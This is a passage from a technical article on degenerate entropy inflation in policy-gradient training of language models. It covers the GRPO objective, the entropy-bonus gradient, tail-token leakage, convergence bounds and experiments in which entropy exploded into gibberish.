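# Degenerate entropy inflation in policy-gradient training with an entropy bonus

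## Policy gradients, entropy and the entropy bonus

Degenerate entropy inflation is a failure in the reinforcement learning of language models, in which a reward for randomness fills the model's output with useless randomness. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring text more likely. Some training set-ups also add an entropy bonus, which grows with the model's uncertainty about each next word. The bonus is meant to make the model explore, i.e. try approaches it would otherwise pass over. But it depends only on how widely the model spreads its probability, so the model can increase it by spreading probability over thousands of words that make no sense in context as well as over a few promising ones. For example, in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B,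 a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, with a small entropy bonus. At training step 40, its entropy rose sharply and its solutions degenerated into largely meaningless strings. A bonus one fifth the size did not have this effect.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The vocabulary is large. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) gives a figure of about 151,643 tokens for the Qwen 2.5 models, which are often used in this research.

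In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added. The environment adds no randomness, so all the randomness comes from the model's own probabilities.

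The reward usually arrives only when the response is complete. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with the known correct answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

### The policy-gradient update

A policy-gradient method raises the expected reward $J(\theta)$ by moving the model's parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction

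$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A_t\right].$$

$\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes this token more likely. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts, which are complete responses sampled from the policy. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The update raises the token's probability when $A_t$ is positive and lowers it when $A_t$ is negative.

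REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, used the raw return in place of $A_t$. This works, but the gradient estimate is noisy. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) explains that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state does not bias the estimate. If the baseline is the expected return, the return minus the baseline estimates the advantage.

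The baseline normally comes from a second neural network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, collects their rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and gives every token of rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose that two of eight rollouts reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or is just a comma. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. An entropy bonus still contributes a gradient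 in that case because it doesn't depend on the rewards.

### The clipped ratio

Sampling rollouts is expensive, so trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the policy that wrote the text. The importance ratio measures the difference, token by token:

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

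where $a_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, $s_{i,t}$ is the prompt plus the text before that token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the time of sampling. The ratio starts at 1. GRPO also computes a clipped ratio, $r^{\text{clip}}_{i,t}=\operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)$. The function clip replaces a ratio outside the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ by the nearer end of the interval. GRPO then maximises

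$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ r^{\text{clip}}_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}\right],$$

with $T_i$ the length of rollout $i$ in tokens.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the clip for PPO, the method that GRPO simplifies, and suggested $\varepsilon=0.2$. With this value, if a token sampled with probability 0.30 has a positive advantage, the objective rises with the token's probability up to 0.36 and is flat above that. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.24 and is flat below that. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when the probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if a token has a negative advantage and its ratio has risen to 1.5, the objective still pushes its probability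 down at full strength.

The clip removes the incentive to push the ratio past its limit, but as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, it does not bound the ratio itself. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one token can move another token's ratio well past the limit. Clipping still helped in Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robotics tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, their method averaged 0.82 with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty. *DeepSeekMath*'s training run made only one update per batch of rollouts, so the ratio was still 1 at each update and the clip never took effect. The clip matters in runs that reuse their data, some of which now allow the ratio more room above 1 than below it.

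The last term in the objective is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give identical next-token probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and included no entropy term in its objective.

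### What entropy measures

The Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$ is

$$\mathcal{H}_t=-\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $v$ runs over every token in it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that is certain of its next token has an entropy of 0. A fair choice between two tokens gives $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats, and a lopsided choice, 90% against 10%, gives 0.33. The maximum belongs to the uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely; for 151,643 tokens it is $\ln 151{,}643\approx11.9$ nats. A handy way to read any value is to exponentiate it, which gives the number of equally likely options that would produce the same entropy: 0.69 nats corresponds to two options and 3 nats to about twenty.

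The sum over the full vocabulary takes a lot of memory, and not every trainer computes it. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* estimates entropy from the 500 highest logits, on the grounds that these hold most of the probability. This is reasonable for a healthy model, but it would be a poor way to detect inflation because it omits the probability that has moved to the other 151,000 tokens. Rescaling the 500 probabilities to sum to 1 would also cap the estimate at $\ln 500\approx6.2$ nats, however flat the true distribution is.

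Training logs usually show a single curve, the average token entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it by averaging $\mathcal{H}_t$ over the positions of each response and then over prompts and responses. An average of 0.3 nats can come from a response with 0.3 nats at every position, or from one with zero entropy at nine positions out of ten and 3 nats at the tenth. Untrained reasoning models look more like the second case, because Jiang and colleagues found high entropy at only a small fraction of positions.

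The entropy of whole responses is a different quantity. *TaylorGAN* (2020), a paper on text generation, writes it as

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)=-\sum_{x}\pi_\theta(x)\log\pi_\theta(x),$$

where $x$ runs over every possible string of tokens and $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability of the entire string. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the response entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the way. A policy that writes 1,000-token responses at an average of 0.3 nats has a response entropy of about 300 nats. If the responses double in length and the average stays put, the response entropy doubles while the curve in the log stays flat.

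Neither number measures whether the responses differ in ways that matter for the task. Taricco's (2026) review, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists the diversity of complete responses separately from token entropy and associates it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@k can distinguish between models with the same single-answer accuracy. If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first problem and never the second, both have an accuracy of 50%. With eight attempts per problem, the first model's pass@8 is over 99%, while the second's is still 50%. *DeepSeekMath* reports that in the first GRPO experiments, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among $k$ answers but left pass@k unchanged, which suggests that training made correct answers more frequent without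 enabling the model to solve new problems.

### The bonus and where it came from

The standard bonus adds average token entropy to the training objective:

$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{PO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\mathcal{H}_t\right],$$

where $J_{\text{PO}}$ is the policy-optimisation objective (GRPO's, say), $|o|$ is the length of the rollout and $\lambda$ is the coefficient that sets the price of a nat. Jiang and colleagues use this form, and the run that exploded had $\lambda=0.005$. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, defines the entropy as a sum over the response instead. With the reward term unchanged, a given $\lambda$ on the sum over a 1,000-token response pushes 1,000 times as hard as the same $\lambda$ on the average. Coefficients from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking what each one multiplies.

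An entropy bonus rewards a policy for being random so that it keeps sampling alternatives. This matters because policy gradients can only reinforce actions that the policy has sampled. If the policy never samples the best action, training keeps strengthening the best of those it did sample, and the policy can settle there permanently. Shen's example for language models is a policy that has learned to put its answers in the correct format but gets them wrong.

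*Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Williams and Peng, 1991) was the first paper to add an entropy bonus to a policy-gradient method. It compared several simple algorithms on function-optimisation tasks, and a variant of REINFORCE with entropy maximisation did especially well on the more hierarchically organised ones. In 2016, Mnih and colleagues revived the idea for A3C, a method that trains many copies of an agent in parallel. They found that the entropy term improved exploration by discouraging early convergence to a poor deterministic policy. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for Atari games and a driving simulator, and to 0.0001 for simulated robots. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues included the bonus as an optional part of PPO's objective. They used 0.01 on Atari and left the bonus out of their robotics comparison, so it did not contribute to the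 robotics scores above.

Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018, gave entropy a larger role. It belongs to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, whose objective Taricco writes (with $\lambda$ for his temperature $\alpha$) as

$$J_{\text{ent}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big\{R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big\}\right],$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts what comes later. The difference from A3C lies in who gets the credit. A3C's entropy gradient at a given step concerns only the distribution at that step. In the maximum-entropy objective, an action also earns credit for the randomness that it makes possible later on. The gradient of the response entropy has the same character: *TaylorGAN*'s derivation gives it the form of a REINFORCE update whose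 reward is the improbability of the text, $-\log\pi_\theta(x)$.

All of these successes came from problems with few actions. A policy for an Atari game has one output per possible move. Jiang and colleagues note that the standard walking and running tasks in simulated robotics require three to six continuous numbers per step, over a few hundred to about a thousand steps. A reasoning model chooses among hundreds of thousands of tokens, several thousand times in a row. In a game with ten moves, the maximum entropy is 2.3 nats, and a completely random player tries every move about once in ten steps, so the effect of a good move soon appears in the score. A language model at its maximum entropy of 11.9 nats would pick one of ten sensible continuations about once in 15,000 tokens.

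GRPO and its close relatives mostly dropped the bonus, and when Shen added one to GRPO in mathematics training, the gains were minimal. Researchers keep returning to it because entropy tends to fall steeply during reward training when nothing counteracts the decline. The coefficient in Jiang and colleagues' failed run was modest by older standards, at half the value A3C and PPO had used on Atari, although the rewards and scaling differ enough that the comparison is rough.

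## Why entropy over the whole vocabulary rewards irrelevant tokens

In most contexts, only a handful of tokens make sense. The other 150,000 or so are tail tokens, each with a probability near zero. Because there are so many of them, a small amount of probability spread over the tail adds a lot of entropy.

### The arithmetic of the tail

Suppose a policy gives two sensible tokens a probability of 50% each. Its entropy is 0.69 nats. Now take 5% of the total probability away from them and spread it evenly over 150,000 tail tokens. The sensible tokens keep 47.5% each, and each tail token gets about one chance in three million. The entropy becomes

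$$-0.95\ln 0.475-0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{150{,}000}\approx0.71+0.75\approx1.45\text{ nats}.$$

The new entropy, 1.45 nats, is more than twice the original value. Four equally likely sensible tokens would give only $\ln4\approx1.39$ nats, so the policy would need at least five to reach 1.45 with sensible tokens alone.

The general rule makes it clear where the gain comes from. If a policy with entropy $\mathcal{H}_{\text{old}}$ moves a fraction $m$ of its probability evenly onto $n$ tokens that had none, its new entropy is

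$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{new}}=(1-m)\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{old}}+h(m)+m\ln n,$$

where $h(m)=-m\ln m-(1-m)\ln(1-m)$ is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities $m$ and $1-m$. Only the last term depends on the number of new tokens. If the 5% goes to one new token, the entropy rises to 0.86 nats. If the policy is playing a game with ten moves, and the 5% goes to the eight moves it wasn't using, the entropy rises to 0.96. With a language model's tail it rises to 1.45, for the same sacrifice of 5%.

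*TRE* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) calls this effect tail leakage. The increase in any one invalid token's probability is negligible, but the sum over more than 100,000 of them is substantial. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) also warns that raising entropy uniformly can move probability to tail tokens.

Two policies can also have the same entropy and behave very differently. The fair choice between two sensible tokens has an entropy of about 0.69 nats, and so does a policy that puts 95.7% on one sensible token and spreads the other 4.3% evenly over the tail. Over ten tokens, the first policy can write 1,024 different passages, all of them sensible. The second can write only one sensible passage, and it produces a noise token about once every 23 tokens. Only $0.957^{100}\approx1.2\%$ of its 100-token passages contain no noise. Both policies receive the same entropy bonus, and a training log records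 the same entropy for both.

### Which tokens the bonus raises

Training acts on the logits, so the effect of the bonus depends on how entropy changes with each logit. Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $\pi_v$ for its probability. Raising $z_v$ raises $\pi_v$ and lowers every other probability, because the softmax makes them sum to 1:

$$\frac{\partial\pi_u}{\partial z_v}=\pi_u(\mathbb{1}[u=v]-\pi_v),$$

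where $\mathbb{1}[u=v]$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the entropy with respect to a probability $\pi_u$ is $-(\log\pi_u+1)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{H}}{\partial z_v}=-\sum_u(\log\pi_u+1)\,\pi_u(\mathbb{1}[u=v]-\pi_v)=-\pi_v(\log\pi_v+1)+\pi_v\sum_u\pi_u(\log\pi_u+1).$$

The last sum equals $1-\mathcal{H}$, so the ones cancel and

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{H}}{\partial z_v}=-\pi_v(\log\pi_v+\mathcal{H}).$$

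*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) uses the gradient in this form. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewrites it in terms of surprisal, $-\log\pi_v$, which is large for improbable tokens. The gradient is then the token's probability times its surprisal minus $\mathcal{H}$, or $\pi_v(-\log\pi_v - \mathcal{H})$. Since entropy is the average surprisal, the bonus raises the logit of every token that is more surprising than average and lowers the rest.

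The bonus raises tokens whose probability is below $e^{-\mathcal{H}}$ and lowers those above it. At an entropy of 1.45 nats, this threshold is about 23%, so in the earlier example the bonus lowers both sensible tokens, which have a probability of 47.5% each, and raises all 150,000 tail tokens. It would also raise a promising alternative at 10%, because the formula distinguishes between tokens only by their probability.

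The size of the push differs between tokens because the gradient contains the factor $\pi_v$. Suppose a policy puts 90% on one token and 10% on a reasonable alternative. The gradient for the alternative is about 0.2. For a tail token with a probability of one in a billion, it is about 0.00000002, ten million times smaller. At this stage, nearly all of the bonus's effect goes to the alternative, which is roughly what its designers intended.

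The total push on the tail depends on how much probability the tail already has. In the table below, this probability is spread evenly over 150,000 tokens, and two sensible tokens split the rest equally. The push is the derivative of entropy with respect to the logit, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

| Probability in the tail | Entropy (nats) | Push on one tail token | Total push on the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
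| 0.0001% | 0.69 | 0.00000000017 | 0.000025 |
| 0.1% | 0.71 | 0.00000012 | 0.018 |
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.0000010 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 1.45 | 0.0000045 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 7.00 | 0.000019 | 2.8 |

The derivatives over the whole vocabulary sum to zero, so the total downward push on the two sensible tokens equals the total upward push on the tail. In the 5% row, each sensible token has a derivative of about −0.34, 75,000 times as large in magnitude as the derivative for a tail token. If every logit could move independently, the tail logits would hardly move. The tail would gain probability mainly because the logits of the sensible tokens fall and the softmax redistributes the probability those tokens lose.

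This makes the tail's growth self-reinforcing. In the same idealised setting, a tail with 1% of the probability grows about 86 times as fast as one with 0.1%. Inflation would therefore start very slowly in a confident policy and speed up once the tail had a noticeable share of the probability.

Other regularisers push much harder on improbable tokens. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) compares entropy with a log barrier, which penalises the policy according to the average of $-\log\pi_v$ over all actions. The barrier's penalty goes to infinity as any probability goes to zero, while entropy stays between 0 and the logarithm of the number of actions. The barrier's gradient pushes each logit up by $1/|\mathcal{V}|-\pi_v$. For a tail token this is about 0.0000067 however improbable the token is, which is about 40,000 times the entropy push in the first row of the table. The entropy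 bonus's weaker push gives some protection to a model with almost no probability in its tail.

A neural network may have less protection than the table suggests, because it computes all its logits from shared parameters and can't adjust 150,000 tail logits independently. Changing a few parameters can shrink the differences between all the logits at once, as raising the sampling temperature does. Tiny gradients on many tail logits can then add up to a sizeable gradient on those parameters.

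### A bound that grows with length and vocabulary

The theoretical case for an entropy bonus is that it speeds up convergence. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, with exact gradients, plain policy gradient approaches its optimum at a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, and that entropy regularisation improves the rate to $e^{-t}$. But the regularised method converges to the policy that maximises reward plus entropy, which earns less reward than the unregularised optimum.

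Shen adapted this analysis to language models, where each step appends one token to the text. Let $V^*$ be the highest achievable expected reward on a prompt and $V(\pi_\theta)$ the policy's own expected reward. Let $T$ be the maximum response length and $N^*$ the number of optimal responses. If the gradient of the regularised objective has a norm of at most $g$, Shen's second proposition gives

$$V^*-V(\pi_\theta)\le\frac{g^2}{2\lambda C}+\lambda\big(T\log|\mathcal{V}|-\log N^*\big),$$

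where $C$ is a quantity that depends on the policy. The first term covers incomplete optimisation. Without a bonus, the corresponding bound is proportional to $g$, so the $g^2$ is an improvement when the gradient is small and $C$ is not. The second term is the bias that the bonus introduces, and it remains even when the gradient is zero.

The bias term grows with response length and vocabulary size and shrinks as the number of optimal responses rises. Length matters more than vocabulary size. Doubling the response length doubles $T\log|\mathcal{V}|$, while doubling a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens raises it by only about 6%, because that adds 0.69 to a logarithm of 11.9. Extra optimal responses reduce the bias substantially only if there are an enormous number of them. Even if two tokens were interchangeable at every position, giving $2^T$ optimal responses, the bias per position would fall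 only from $11.9\lambda$ to $11.2\lambda$, with entropy measured in nats.

With realistic numbers, the bound is too loose to be useful. Shen trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with responses of up to 3,072 tokens and, in the comparison run with an ordinary bonus, $\lambda=0.002$. If this coefficient multiplies the sum of the token entropies, as in the proposition, the bias term is about 73 for a single optimal response. A verifiable reward is at most 1, so the reward lost cannot exceed 1 even without the bound.

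The figure of 73 is so large because the proof replaces the policy's own entropy with the maximum possible entropy, $T\log|\mathcal{V}|$, which only a uniform policy reaches. With the policy's own entropy, the bias term is $\lambda$ times the amount by which that entropy exceeds $\log N^*$. This is at most 1.8 for a policy that averages 0.3 nats per token over 3,072 tokens. The 73 therefore describes a policy whose entropy has already exploded, and the proposition doesn't show that training leads to such a policy.

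The first term has a similar problem because $C$ contains the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives to any token. With 151,643 tokens, that probability is at most 1 in 151,643, so its square is at most about $4\times10^{-11}$. Even for a single-token response, the first term at $\lambda=0.002$ would fall below 1 only if $g$ were below about $4\times10^{-7}$. Shen notes that the faster rate requires $C$ to stay away from zero, and a language model with a normal, concentrated distribution would badly violate that condition.

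The proposition also assumes a tabular softmax policy, in which every token has its own freely adjustable logit after every possible text, whereas a real network shares parameters. The bound doesn't separate the tail from other mistakes, because it counts both a plausible but wrong step and a meaningless token as non-optimal. The proposition does establish that the guarantee for an ordinary bonus gets weaker as the space of responses grows.

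### An older result, and a different entropy

Robotics researchers had found the same dependence on the number of actions some years earlier. In *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, Lee, Choi and Oh (2017) proved that the performance error from Shannon entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. They also observed that a softmax policy tends to give non-negligible probability to actions with very little value, and that this worsens with more actions. In their example, an agent moves around a plane by choosing from either 9 or 49 velocities, and the softmax policy loses more with 49.

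Their alternative was a form of Tsallis entropy, $\tfrac12(1-\sum_v\pi_v^2)$, which uses squared probabilities instead of logarithms. The optimal policy under this bonus gives exactly zero probability to actions whose value falls below a threshold. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) makes the same comparison between the error terms. The Tsallis error term contains $(|\mathcal{A}|-1)/(2|\mathcal{A}|)$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and the Shannon error term contains $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. These are 0.45 and 2.3 for ten actions, and 0.5 and 11.9 for 151,643 actions.

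The Tsallis formula also gives different scores to the two policies that had equal Shannon entropy. The even choice between two sensible tokens scores 0.25, and the policy with 4.3% of its probability in the tail scores 0.04. So the large reward for the tail comes from the logarithm in Shannon's formula, and other measures of randomness don't necessarily produce it.

### The synthetic test

Shen tested the effect of sparse optimal actions in an artificial task because the number of optimal responses to a real question is hard to control. The policy chooses one of 100,000 actions. Of these, 1, 5, 10 or 15 are optimal and earn a reward of 1, another 500 earn 0.2, and the rest earn nothing. The policy is a table of 100,000 logits, trained on batches of 64 samples. Shen chose the coefficients by grid search and averaged the results over 20 runs.

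The bonus improved on training without one when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions, but the improvement disappeared when there were few. Shen defines few as fewer than five in one passage and as five or fewer in another, so the result for exactly five is unclear. Shen's proposed remedy, which restricts the bonus to the more probable actions, still helped when there were few optimal actions.

The direction of the result agrees with the proposition, but the bias term is too small to explain it. Shen's coefficients for the ordinary bonus were 0.0005, or 0.0007 with a single optimal action. Putting them into the formula gives a bias of 0.004 with 15 optimal actions and 0.008 with one. Both are under 1% of the maximum reward, which isn't enough to cancel a worthwhile gain.

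A more likely explanation is that the optimal actions are hard to find. Shen drew the starting logits from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for the optimal actions and 500 random others, and on 0 for the rest. This was meant to imitate a pre-trained model, but the resulting policy is close to random. Its entropy is about 11.0 nats out of a possible 11.5, and nearly 99% of its probability lies outside the favoured group. On average, it would sample an optimal action about once in 39 batches if there were 15 of them, and about once in 580 if there were only one. Making such a policy more uniform does little to make a rare action more frequent. A trained language model starts with most of its probability on a few tokens, so the test gives little evidence of how a bonus would inflate that model's tail.

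### One step with one correct token

The simplest problem of this kind has an exact solution. The policy writes one token. The correct token earns a reward of 1, and each of $n$ other tokens earns 0. The objective is the expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy. As *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) sets out, the best policy for a one-step problem of this form is a softmax of the rewards divided by the coefficient:

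$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{R_v/\lambda}}{\sum_u e^{R_u/\lambda}},$$

where $R_v$ is the reward for token $v$. The correct token has weight $e^{1/\lambda}$ and each of the others has weight 1, so the total probability of noise is

$$P_{\text{noise}}=\frac{n}{e^{1/\lambda}+n}.$$

Noise takes half the probability when $e^{1/\lambda}=n$, i.e. when $\lambda=1/\ln n$. For 150,000 tail tokens this is about 0.084. The change around this value is abrupt:

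| $\lambda$ | Probability of noise at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 87% |
| 0.084 | 50% |
| 0.07 | 9% |
| 0.06 | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% |
| 0.005 | about $2\times10^{-82}$ |

A larger vocabulary lowers the threshold, but not by much. In a game with one good move and nine bad ones, the bad moves together get half the probability at $\lambda\approx0.46$. Increasing the number of wrong options from 9 to 150,000 divides the threshold by between five and six, and a vocabulary of a million tokens would only lower it to 0.072.

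Some failures fit this calculation. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy dropped suddenly at $\lambda=0.1$, above the threshold. But Jiang and colleagues' run exploded at $\lambda=0.005$, about one seventeenth of the threshold, even though the optimal one-step policy at that coefficient would almost never write a noise token.

Longer responses don't remove the discrepancy by themselves. Suppose exactly one response of $T$ tokens is correct. If $\lambda$ multiplies the sum of the token entropies, the same calculation gives a threshold of $1/(T\ln|\mathcal{V}|)$, or about 0.00008 for 1,000 tokens. But Jiang and colleagues multiplied the average, so the effective coefficient on the response entropy is $\lambda/T$, the length cancels, and the threshold returns to 0.084. At $\lambda=0.005$, a uniform policy would receive a bonus of only 0.06, compared with a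 reward of 1 for a correct answer. A policy that could solve the problems would therefore lose far more reward by producing gibberish than it gained in entropy bonus, yet the real run still ended in gibberish.

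## How the inflation spreads through a response and ends in gibberish

A real model writes many tokens in a row, unlike the policy in the one-step problem, so a noise token can affect everything it writes afterwards.

### The run that exploded

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. At each training step, the model generated eight rollouts of up to 3,072 tokens for each of 128 prompts, and the trainer made 16 updates on the batch. The team dropped the KL penalty and let the importance ratio rise to 1.28 before clipping.

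With $\lambda=0.001$, entropy still fell early in training, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.5%, compared with 44.2% without a bonus. With $\lambda=0.005$ and otherwise identical settings, entropy exploded at step 40 of a planned 714.

They then gave the original model and the exploded step-40 model the same question from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The original model put nearly all of its probability for the first token on a few sensible words, while the exploded model's distribution was almost uniform, with many meaningless tokens near the top of the ranking. In the rest of the original model's response, the few high-entropy tokens were often words that steer the reasoning, such as "To", "Once" and "Then". In the exploded model's response, entropy was high at nearly every position, and the text made no sense. The same pattern appeared on questions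 from AIME 2025. Comparing two checkpoints can't show the order of these changes, such as whether the first token's distribution flattened before or after the later ones.

### From one odd token to the next

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the entropy explosion may be a chain reaction from token to token. If the model samples a word from an unrelated topic halfway through an equation, the context no longer resembles its training text, and the model becomes less certain about the next token. Its distribution flattens, which puts more probability in the tail and makes a second stray token more likely. That token makes the context even less like the training text.

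A longer response gives this reaction more chances to start. If each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of being noise, a response of $T$ tokens contains no noise with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. Huang, Lu and colleagues use this formula to explain why entropy bonuses fail on long chains of reasoning. With $\epsilon=0.1\%$, a 300-token response is free of noise 74% of the time, and a 3,072-token response only 5% of the time. The first noise token can also damage everything after it, which is on average 14% of the shorter response and 69% of the longer one. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a noise token, but it sometimes can.

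Huang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different limits on response length, using MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With short limits (512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown), a bonus with $\lambda=0.0001$ or $0.001$ improved accuracy. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every coefficient they tried lowered accuracy on MATH. On Countdown, $\lambda=0.01$ lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens. At 512 tokens it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero.

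This fits the formula, but the experiment varied only the length limit and the coefficient, so it can't establish that noise tokens caused the losses. The smaller bonuses also reduced accuracy little, if at all. At a limit of 8,192 tokens, $\lambda=0.001$ lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH by 0.4 points and raised a 7B model's by 0.14.

The exploded model was already uncertain about its first token, which only the prompt precedes, so a chain reaction within the response can't be the whole explanation either. Training must have changed the parameters in a way that flattens distributions even in ordinary contexts.

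The gradient formula suggests how this could happen. Once some rollouts contain noise, the positions after the noise become training data, and the bonus pushes hardest on the tail at positions where the tail already has a lot of probability. In the earlier example with two sensible tokens, the total push is about 18 times as large with 50% of the probability in the tail as with 1%. All positions share the same parameters, so updates from the broken passages can flatten the distributions in clean ones. The next batch of rollouts would then contain more noise. Jiang and colleagues' evidence is compatible with this feedback between batches but doesn't test it.

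### Why a small bonus can outweigh a large reward

The bonus in the exploded run was tiny next to the reward for a correct answer, but training never compares a good policy with a gibberish one. It moves in small steps, and the direction of each step depends on how the reward and the bonus push at the current policy. Under Dr. GRPO, their combined push on the logit of token $v$ is, on average, roughly

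$$\pi_v\big[(p_v-\bar p)+\lambda(-\log\pi_v-\mathcal{H})\big],$$

where $p_v$ is the chance of a correct answer if the response continues with $v$, and $\bar p$ is the average chance at that position. The formula applies to the first update on a batch and assumes that the reward and the entropy have the same weight per token.

A noise token therefore gains probability if it lowers the chance of success by less than $\lambda$ times its excess surprisal. With two sensible tokens and 0.1% of the probability in the tail, a tail token's surprisal exceeds the entropy by about 18 nats. The break-even drop in success is then about 9 percentage points at $\lambda=0.005$ and about 2 points at $\lambda=0.001$. If the policy solves a problem half the time, a noise token that ruins the answer lowers the chance of success by 50 points, and the reward easily outweighs either bonus. If the policy solves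 the problem only 5% of the time, the token can lower it by at most 5 points, so the bonus outweighs the reward at $\lambda=0.005$ but not at $\lambda=0.001$.

This could explain why one of Jiang and colleagues' runs exploded and the other didn't, but it is a calculation, not a measurement. It also assumes equal weights, which may be wrong for their run. As printed, their objective sums the reward term over a response's tokens but averages the entropy term, which would weight the reward much more heavily.

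**Filler tokens.** Many token choices, such as "so" or "thus", don't affect the answer. The reward raises a filler word's probability when the word appears in a correct rollout and lowers it when the word appears in a wrong one, so over many rollouts these changes mostly cancel. The bonus pushes towards a flatter distribution every time. If the reward's pushes are independent and random, their sum grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the sum of a steady push grows in proportion to the number of updates. Jiang and colleagues' trainer had made 640 updates by step 40, so a steady push about one twenty-fifth the size of the random ones would have had a comparable total effect by then. This is also inference, since they did not measure the two pushes separately.

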